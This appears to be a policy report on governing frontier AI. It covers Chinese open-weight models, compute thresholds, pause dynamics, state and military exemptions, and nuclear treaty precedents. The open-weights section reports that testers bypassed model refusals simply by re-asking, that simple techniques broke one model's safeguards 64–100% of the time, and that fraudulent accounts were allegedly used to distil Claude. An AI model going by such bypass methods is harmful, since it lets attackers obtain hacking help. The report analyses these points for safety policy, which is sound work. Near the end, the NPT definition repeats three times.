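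The controls' effect on China's willingness to join an agreement is the hardest to judge. A country that expects others to deny it chips has reason to see a pause as locking it into second place. Washington could also trade the controls for safety commitments, but so far it has traded them for other things. It suspended the ownership rule in 2025 as part of a truce that also eased Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, the metals that electronics and weapons makers need. Trump has also rejected working with China on AI safety, so Chinese reluctance can't fully explain the lack of an agreement.

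Zhipu had already signed the Seoul commitments when the United States added it to the Entity List, a month before its safety framework was due. The listing probably isn't why Zhipu failed to publish a framework, because 01.AI and MiniMax, which the United States had not listed, also failed to publish one.

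## DeepSeek and Moonshot, late arrivals that publish their models

DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese companies founded in 2023, didn't sign the Seoul commitments, and at the time nobody had much reason to invite them. DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, had released its V2 model only two weeks before the May 2024 summit. V2 scores 125.5 on Epoch AI's index, just below the original GPT-4, but it was one of many Chinese models. Moonshot was known in China for Kimi, a chatbot that could read very long documents. Eight months after the summit, DeepSeek had a model close to OpenAI's best.

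Both companies also publish their models' weights. Adding them to a list would bind what they do next, but it wouldn't affect the copies that other people already have.

### What DeepSeek built and what it cost

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on 20 January 2025. Much of each model consists of sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), so it needs far less computation than its size suggests.

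DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 by giving the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and rewarding it for getting them right. The model learned to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had shown that this worked when it released o1-preview in September 2024, but it had kept its method private, while DeepSeek published its own.

R1 scores 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, against 142.3 for OpenAI's o1, which came out a month earlier. The margins of error overlap. Raschka, using a different index, puts R1 at 130 days behind, which is the time between the releases of OpenAI's o1-preview and R1.

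DeepSeek's technical report on V3 lists 2.788 million hours of training on Nvidia H800 processors, which Nvidia had designed for China under the first export rules. The company assumed a rental price of $2 per processor-hour, for a total of $5.6 million. In 2025 it added that the extra training for R1 had cost $294,000.

These sums cover only the final training runs. DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that it had left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also left out salaries and the price of the hardware. DeepSeek used 2,048 processors for about two months. If each cost $30,000, the cluster came to roughly $60 million, or about eleven times the headline figure.

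Epoch AI has tried to measure how much other companies spend on research computing beyond final training runs. It compares a company's total spending on research computing with the cost of the final training runs for models released a quarter later. At OpenAI in 2024, most research computing went to experiments and unreleased models. A law that covers companies by research budget would need the total, which DeepSeek hasn't published.

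Compute thresholds, however, apply to the final training run. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The European Commission's formula, 6 × P × D, with P as the 37 billion active parameters and D as the training tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. R1's reinforcement learning added little compute, so R1 fell well below both thresholds even though it nearly matched o1.

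### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot trained K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). About 32 billion of its parameters are active at a time, so the same formula gives 3.0 × 10^24 operations. Press reports put the cost of K2 Thinking, a reasoning version released that November, at $4.6 million. Moonshot replied that the number wasn't official and that much of the cost was research and experiments.

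K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, was much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it was almost twice the size of DeepSeek's largest model. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and first on WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages without knowing which model built them. Moonshot conceded in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

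*Kimi K3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, contrasts the two Chinese successes. DeepSeek had been unusually quick to move to reasoning models, while Moonshot scaled up known ingredients such as data, algorithms and training environments. DeepSeek's R1 cost about a thirtieth as much to use as OpenAI's o1, but Moonshot didn't sell K3 as a cheap substitute.

K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

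The K3 announcement gave neither training compute nor cost. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the model uses 104.2 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations at 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion. If it used slightly more text for K3, the model is above the threshold and Moonshot loses the open-source exemption. Crossing California's threshold in pretraining alone would take 160 trillion tokens, though reinforcement learning would add to the total compute.

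### How newcomers catch up

A company that starts late needs less computing power than the pioneers did. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek used about a sixth of that for V3, and the March 2025 version of V3 scores almost eleven points higher than GPT-4. Moonshot says that K3's design and training recipes make it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. That is less than the sixfold yearly gain across the field that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, but Moonshot achieved it in a year while short of chips.

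Some of the gain comes from reading competitors' papers. K3 uses a method DeepSeek introduced with V2 for compressing attention, the model's way of relating words to each other. Moonshot also adopted DeepSeek's approach to spreading work evenly among a model's experts, its specialized subnetworks, and made it more precise. It then published its improvements. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists code for faster attention and tools for running AI agents at scale among Moonshot's releases. A control on model weights wouldn't stop any of this sharing, because the methods are in the papers.

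Distillation is the most contested route. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek has said it didn't deliberately train R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages used to train V3 contained some AI-written text.

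Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not past them. Distillation's role in pretraining appears limited. At 2,000 tokens each, Moonshot's exchanges would total about 7 billion tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the text used to pretrain K2. A few billion well-chosen tokens could still matter a great deal later in training, when a model learns to reason, write code and use tools.

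scaling01 looked for distillation's effect in the rate of progress. Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having fewer chips. That could be distillation. It could also be that following is easier than leading, or that the index rewards skills that are easy to train for. The author doesn't think the timing is a good estimate of when large-scale distillation began.

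Both companies also had money. High-Flyer's trading profits paid for DeepSeek's early chips, and Alibaba put about $800 million into Moonshot. But money hasn't been enough to put Amazon ahead. Amazon designs its own AI chips, runs the largest cloud business in the world and faces no export controls at home, yet Raschka puts its Ergo 177 days behind the best closed models, compared with 93 for K3.1 Pro.

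Amazon is much easier to bind. It signed the Seoul commitments and Europe's Code of Practice, and an American court can collect a fine from it. But Ergo may fall outside California's law for the same reason as Moonshot's models. With 55 billion active parameters, it would need about 300 trillion tokens of pretraining, nearly twenty times what Moonshot used for K2, to reach the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. Unless another Amazon model has crossed that threshold, or Ergo had an enormous amount of reinforcement learning, the law's duties don't apply to Amazon.

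### How many will cross the thresholds

In 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would pass the 10^26 threshold, with 90% confidence in each range. They also expected the number of new models passing the thresholds to rise each year. Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025.

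Nobody has published a full count for 2026, because developers rarely disclose their compute. The forecast for 10^25 looks reasonable, since the leading open models from China were well below that threshold in 2025 and K3 was at or above it a year later. The forecast for 10^26 looks more doubtful, because Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below that threshold. If other leading companies have become as efficient, the count could be lower than forecast even as the number of dangerous models keeps rising.

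Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it covered a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This threshold would spare regulators from supervising hundreds of ordinary models, but it favours efficient latecomers. If the largest run had taken 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and K3 would reach it only if Moonshot had pretrained it on about 80 trillion tokens.

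### Why published weights escape rules for developers

Even if Moonshot agreed to every duty in the White House accord, K3.1 Pro would stay on Hugging Face and on the computers of everyone who had downloaded it. Moonshot couldn't recall the model or see who was using it. A closed developer like OpenAI can cut off a customer who asks for help with an attack or fix a weak safeguard for everyone at once.

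*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these losses as permanent. The remaining safeguards are mostly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and people who have the weights can often undo it easily. These safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

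Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of Z.ai's model between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. But the American government's AI testing centre separately judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and the nonprofit SaferAI found that its predecessor refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported.

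Location makes the problem worse for legislators. A person in Brazil can download a Chinese model from an American website and run it on a server in Malaysia. California law places its duties on the developer, a company in Beijing that has no record of the download.

The largest published models can still be controlled through the companies that rent out computing hardware. K3's weights are a 1.56-terabyte download, about 20 times what an H100's memory can hold, and Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 processors. Few criminals have that hardware, so most would have to rent it, and the rental company could watch for misuse. This would delay misuse more than prevent it, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

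A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Someone could train that knowledge back in, but getting suitable data and computing power is harder than talking a model out of a refusal.

### Three months behind, or seven

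How long the leaders' restraint could last depends on how far behind the outsiders are, and the estimates vary widely.

| Estimate | Model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best open models since January | Epoch's general index | 4 months |
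| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch's general index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka measures the lag by counting back from a given date to the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched the open model's score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model is released. The "three months" figure is therefore the lag on 3 December.

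The hacking estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Part of the difference is that Barry measured another company's model, a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. But newer Kimi models may not have closed the gap if Moonshot did remove hacking data.

How far behind an open model appears also depends on the test. scaling01 found that short coding tasks and agent work make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and that K3 did much worse on hard mathematics, where it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. An open model that hadn't yet matched those jumps could look far behind on hacking but close behind on office work.

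Developers can also train for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, which suggests that the shortest estimates understate it. None of the estimates include laboratories' unreleased models, so the real lag is longer still.

The lag in hacking skills may nevertheless be shrinking. AISI measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May, ten weeks before Moonshot announced K3, Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills.

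### If the leaders stop

The lag determines how long a pause could last before an outsider catches up. Suppose the outsider is three months behind and continues at normal speed. If the covered companies stop completely, it catches up in three months. If they slow to half speed, it gains only half a month of normal progress on them each month and catches up in six months.

In general, the outsider catches up in time L / (v − s), where L is the lag, v is the outsider's speed and s is the leaders' speed, both as a share of the normal speed.

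| Speed of the covered companies | Outsider at full speed | Outsider at three-quarters speed | Outsider at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Quarter speed | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half speed | 6 months | 12 months | Never |

The right-hand columns show an outsider that was partly copying the leaders and slows down when they do. If both fall to half speed, the gap stays the same. In hacking, where the lag is 6.5 months, an outsider at full speed would catch up in 6.5 months if the leaders stopped and in 13 months if they halved their speed.

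The outsider's "full speed" is uncertain. By scaling01's estimates, K3 was about 5.5 points behind Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. Anthropic had been gaining 25 points a year and would cover that distance in 2.6 months, while Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year and would need 4.8 months. A lag measured by looking back at the leader's progress can therefore understate how long a slower company takes to catch up. Scaling01 projected from the trends of individual Chinese companies that one of them would match Mythos Preview 6.6 to 12.5 months after its April release, compared with a backward-looking lag of about five months.

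During a pause, the paused companies would probably still sell access to their existing models, so an outsider could keep distilling them and would slow down mainly as it caught up. If Amodei is right that distillation can't take a developer past its source, the danger comes when the outsider overtakes the leaders, which would take longer than catching up. But Moonshot invented some of K3's methods itself, so it would be risky to plan a long pause on the assumption that it can't keep advancing on its own.

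### The argument over open weights

In July 2026, days after Moonshot announced K3, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed an open letter urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

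Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not address his two main worries. The first is that an authoritarian government could have stronger AI than America's, and the most dangerous such model might never be published. The second is misuse by attackers, who are unlikely to be American firms that would obey the ban. He proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

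The letter's signatories argue that open models strengthen competition, and customers seem to agree. The head of the software company Kong told Axios that use of open models had surged because the flagship closed ones were too expensive, and Mozilla's Krikorian said the alternatives could cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. Testing only the most capable models would not affect most of these products. It would affect the companies trying to compete at the very top, whose models could also do the most damage. Commercial interest doesn't show who is right, because both sides have one. When more people run their own models, Nvidia sells more chips and Anthropic sells fewer subscriptions.

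Openness also lets outsiders inspect a model. AISI's researchers need access to weights for some of their safety work, and people who run a model themselves can be sure that its developer won't change or withdraw it. But Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. If a researcher finds a flaw in published weights, the developer can release a corrected version but can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

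For poorer countries, the case for publishing models rests on access. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs offline on the phone. Limits on frontier models wouldn't affect that model. But a clinic or government that wants a strong model and can't send its data abroad may depend on what Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes. It may also fear that an American company could cut it off, as Anthropic has done to firms with Chinese owners. Capabilities that are at the frontier today fit on modest hardware a year later, so a limit on frontier weights would delay such users until regulators allowed the release of older models.

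Supporters of limits answer that some capabilities favour attackers, contrary to the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more. Amodei thinks biology is a likely counterexample, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines take years to develop and distribute. In software, the evidence is mixed. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to trusted defenders, who used the time before a comparable open model existed to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important programs. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that it was already too late to keep such skills from malicious users. That may be true of hacking at that level, but a limit on the next release could still matter for abilities that no open model has yet.

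Amodei would use tests to decide which open models are too dangerous, and he accepts that testing has to be global to work, with the Chinese government taking part. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would suffer from them too. American testing rules could keep Amazon from publishing a future Ergo that failed the tests, but they couldn't stop Moonshot from posting the weights of its next model.

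## Government laboratories and military programmes

Requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model would leave a large gap if governments exempted their own models. Legislators and officials have written most AI rules with companies in mind, and many of these rules don't cover state labs, meaning the laboratories and programmes that a government owns, runs or directs. Some texts exclude state labs explicitly, and others never mention them.

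### Exclusions in the legal texts

The EU's AI Act excludes systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption considerably. Under *Recital 24* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a military system comes back under the rules if someone later uses it for civilian, humanitarian or police work, and a product sold for both military and civilian purposes is covered from the start. The exemption also concerns systems, meaning finished applications, while the duties on frontier developers apply to the general-purpose models underneath. If Mistral sells the same model to banks and to the French army, it keeps its duties as a provider.

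The preamble justifies the exclusion mainly on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law governs armed force. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a legal forum, notes that negotiators settled the exclusion in the final stages of the talks, and that national security is hard to separate from public security. An intelligence agency and a police force might use the same software to follow the same suspect, but only the police would have to comply with the Act.

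The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention applies first to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, and each government decides how to deal with other companies. A ministry that uses AI to assess benefit claims is therefore covered more firmly than a chatbot company.

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) excludes most of what a military laboratory does. A state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security, as long as they respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is outside the convention altogether. The European Commission (2025), in its proposal for the EU to join, traced the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's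 founding statute.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a "blanket exemption" and points out that it applies to any type of entity, so it covers private contractors as well as spy agencies. The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption may matter more for frontier AI than the other two, because a training run is research of this kind.

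The American state laws have no general military clause. New York's law leaves government bodies out of its definition of a "person", but private contractors run most of the US Energy Department's laboratories. For example, a company set up by a university and a research nonprofit operates Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. That company is arguably a "person", so a large enough training run there could make the company a frontier developer, although the Constitution limits how far a state can regulate federal work.

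Mascellino's summary of the four layers of the White House accord mentions no government programme. Trump also signed the accord, but his signature created no obligations for the Pentagon or the Energy Department.

### What governments are building

On the public evidence, governments mostly use or subsidise other people's frontier models instead of training their own.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, directs American defence and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models, but allows them to develop AI internally where a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons. A month earlier, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive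 on AI* (2026).

The Energy Department comes closer to being a developer. It leads the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. New India Abroad's *Trump launches ‘genesis mission’ to drive AI-led US innovation* describes the mission as bringing together national laboratories, industry, universities and national security facilities. The order that created it calls for scientific foundation models trained on federal data, but the mission relies on companies for general-purpose models. Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* that 24 companies signed memoranda with the government that December. They included every company that later joined the accord except Meta, along with Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, neither of which joined.

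The US Department of Energy could train a frontier model if it chose to. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors at Argonne National Laboratory. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. The government would still need the data, the methods and several hundred people who know how to use them, most of whom work for AI companies.

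China's best-known state-funded institutes have moved away from the frontier. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the science ministry and the city government helped set up in 2018, trained WuDao 2.0 in 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The academy has since concentrated on smaller multimodal models, search tools and evaluation. Some people who worked on WuDao, including Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, went on to lead private companies.

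Shanghai AI Laboratory still trains language models, but most of them are small. It trained InternLM3, which has 8 billion parameters, on 4 trillion tokens. By the European Commission's formula, that took about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fiftieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It built Intern-S1, a larger science model, from Alibaba's Qwen3. In July 2025 the laboratory published a risk management framework for frontier AI, written with the consultancy Concordia AI. The Chinese signatories at Seoul had not done as much by then. Neither institute looks like a key actor today. A secret military programme might be one, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

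In the Gulf, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, came nearest to the frontier with Falcon 180B in September 2023. Training it took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, more than DeepSeek needed for V3 a year later, and it was the largest open-weight model of its time. The institute's later models have been much smaller. The Emirati company G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, is building a data centre campus that OpenAI plans to use, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which sells Arabic models and computing capacity. G42 and Humain matter more as hosts for other developers than as developers. The Swiss universities behind Apertus train from scratch, but their largest 2025 model took about 6 × 10^24 operations. South Korea has lent processors to competing private teams instead of building its own laboratory.

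### Three developers near the boundary

Suppose three organisations each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The first is a defence ministry's laboratory that supplies only the army. The second is a company that a government owns and directs, and it sells a chatbot worldwide. The third is an independent company with public products and a classified contract.

| Developer | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | New York's RAISE Act | White House accord |
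|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry laboratory | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| State-directed company | Covered | Covered when it acts for the state; otherwise its government chooses the method | Probably covered | Outside unless it signs |
| Company with a classified contract | Covered, except for purely military systems | Defence work outside; otherwise its government chooses the method | Covered | Covered if it signed |

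The ministry laboratory's position depends on what it does with the model. If it also sold access to hospitals, it would become a provider in Europe, as any public authority can. Under the convention it would be a public authority like any other, and in New York it would still not count as a "person".

It is less clear whether New York's law covers state-directed companies. In the New York State Senate's text, the definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that everything listed before it, including companies, must be nongovernmental too. A state-owned firm's lawyers could therefore argue that it isn't a "person". The government that owns the firm isn't one either, so the government's revenue may not count towards the $500 million that would make the firm a large developer.

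Outsiders would also struggle to say when a company is under state direction. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including those on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide until the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. Few people would call Anthropic a state lab just because the government briefly decided who could use its models. A workable definition probably needs something more lasting, such as majority state ownership, orders about what to train, or a government as the only customer.

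A company with a classified contract remains a covered developer, but nobody outside the government can check its work under that contract. If the company has signed the accord, an outside auditor without a security clearance could examine only its commercial work.

### When the government is the user

A company may remain formally bound by its duties but lose the means to carry them out. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon and wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, though a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation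 Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

NSPM-11 makes that argument general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though exceptions of up to a year are allowed. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

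Some commitments would survive the use of models on classified networks, because developers carry them out before the army receives anything. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse certain requests, or decline to build it at all. Commitments that need continuing access are harder to keep. On a network it can't see, the developer can't watch for misuse, suspend a user, or quickly repair a faulty safeguard. The accord's first layer includes monitoring after release, so a signatory with models on classified networks can keep that promise only as far as the government lets it.

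The government also has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a supplier that can switch off a system during an operation endangers the people using it.

*A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*, a proposal on the Alignment Forum, is meant to preserve a company's limits on government work by sorting uses. Those near its restrictions on targeting and profiling would run only in the company's cloud, where it could monitor and suspend them. Isolated military networks would get narrower models with the relevant abilities removed. But under NSPM-11, agencies are to use their contracts to remove the company's power to suspend, so a company that insisted on it would risk losing the work.

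A developer that releases a model's weights openly has no contract to enforce. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms barred military use.

### Declarations on military AI

States have made only voluntary promises about their own military AI. Most came from a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The United States also wrote a declaration that calls for legal reviews, testing, senior oversight and a way to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

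| Declaration | States endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| American political declaration, November 2023 | Over 50 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul blueprint for action, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 35 | No | No | No |

China endorsed only the first and vaguest of these declarations, and by 2026 the United States had stopped signing them as well. Fewer than half of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the declaration produced there. India did not endorse any of the first three. Even full participation would not have restrained frontier development, because the declarations cover how armed forces use AI and do not limit the systems they train.

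In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one narrow point, that humans and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A month earlier, Biden had issued a White House memorandum with accompanying guidance that forbade removing people from such decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift from prioritising careful governance to prioritising fast adoption.

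All 193 member states of the United Nations took part in its first global dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026, where Secretary-General António Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The General Assembly had set up the dialogue to cover non-military AI.

### Why governments exempt themselves

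Governments have practical reasons for keeping their own programmes out of coordination schemes. A safety report on a military model could reveal to a rival which weapons the model helps design or which networks it can break into. An auditor would need access to secrets, and each additional person with access raises the risk of a leak. The recognised nuclear powers similarly keep their military sites out of nuclear inspections.

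Deterrence is the other main argument for the exemption. NSPM-11 aims for a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", and a government that believes its rivals are training in secret will not want to publish its own limits. NSPM-11 still sets rules for military AI. It requires standard methods for testing and evaluation and an annual policy review, and it makes commanders accountable for the results. But the agencies that use the systems write and enforce these rules, some of which are in a classified annex, so foreign governments cannot confirm compliance.

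The objection to exempting state programmes from a pause is that the work would move into them, a form of leakage. NSPM-11 already provides much of what such a move would need. It orders a plan for high-security computing facilities, special hiring and pay for technical staff, a reserve of outside AI experts for agencies to call on, and exchanges for sharing models between agencies. If American companies stopped large training runs tomorrow, their researchers and processors would be idle, and the Pentagon would have the authority and a motive to use them. China could do the same with its companies' staff. Each government would then have reason to treat the other's civilian pause as a cover for state development.

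Moving advanced AI development into government labs would take time, because no known state lab is close to the frontier. Military users depend on the companies' models, so a pause on companies would also slow the armed forces at first. How long the slowdown lasts depends on whether contractors may keep working under government orders. If they may, the same people could continue the work in the same buildings.

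A narrower exemption might meet part of the objection. Governments could keep secret how they use existing models while accepting the same limits as everyone else on training new ones. Inspectors would then need to know how much computing power a site was using for training, which reveals less than how the military uses the finished model. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes further by presuming that any development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence unless the treaty's authority has approved it. Under that presumption, a defence ministry would need permission for a large training run and would have to give outsiders enough information to decide whether to grant it.

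## Arms control treaties and the states they name

Arms control treaties bind governments, and most of them limit the kind of military programme that AI rules leave out, so many people who worry about AI look to them as a model. An assembly of Nobel laureates issued a joint appeal on the AI and nuclear arms races in Rome in July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The negotiators of each arms control treaty had to decide which states it needed, and they did so in very different ways.

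### A cut-off date for nuclear powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Five states meet the definition: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone else and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire such weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

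The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no government could rush to qualify. The rule was also easy to apply, because it depended on whether a nuclear explosion had happened by a certain day.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a nuclear-weapon state is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India exploded its first device in May 1974, more than seven years after the cutoff. Both India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. Israel has never confirmed having any, though outside experts are confident that it does. None of the three has joined the treaty. They could join at any time, but only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean giving up their weapons and opening their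 nuclear sites to inspectors. South Africa did this in 1991, after dismantling the six bombs it had secretly built. India has always called the treaty discriminatory and shows no sign of joining.

Moving the date would be extremely hard. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the atomic energy agency's board. Moving the date would also show other governments that a state can get its weapons recognised by waiting long enough.

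The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 parties. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme explain part of this, but the treaty also gave governments reason to believe that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons either. However, the three states that stayed out have no duties under it, and many members resent the permanent privilege it gives five countries.

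North Korea, the ninth nuclear power, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article X allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and needed to wait only one more day. It tested a bomb in 2006. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the treaty sets no penalty for a state that builds up nuclear skills as a member and then leaves.

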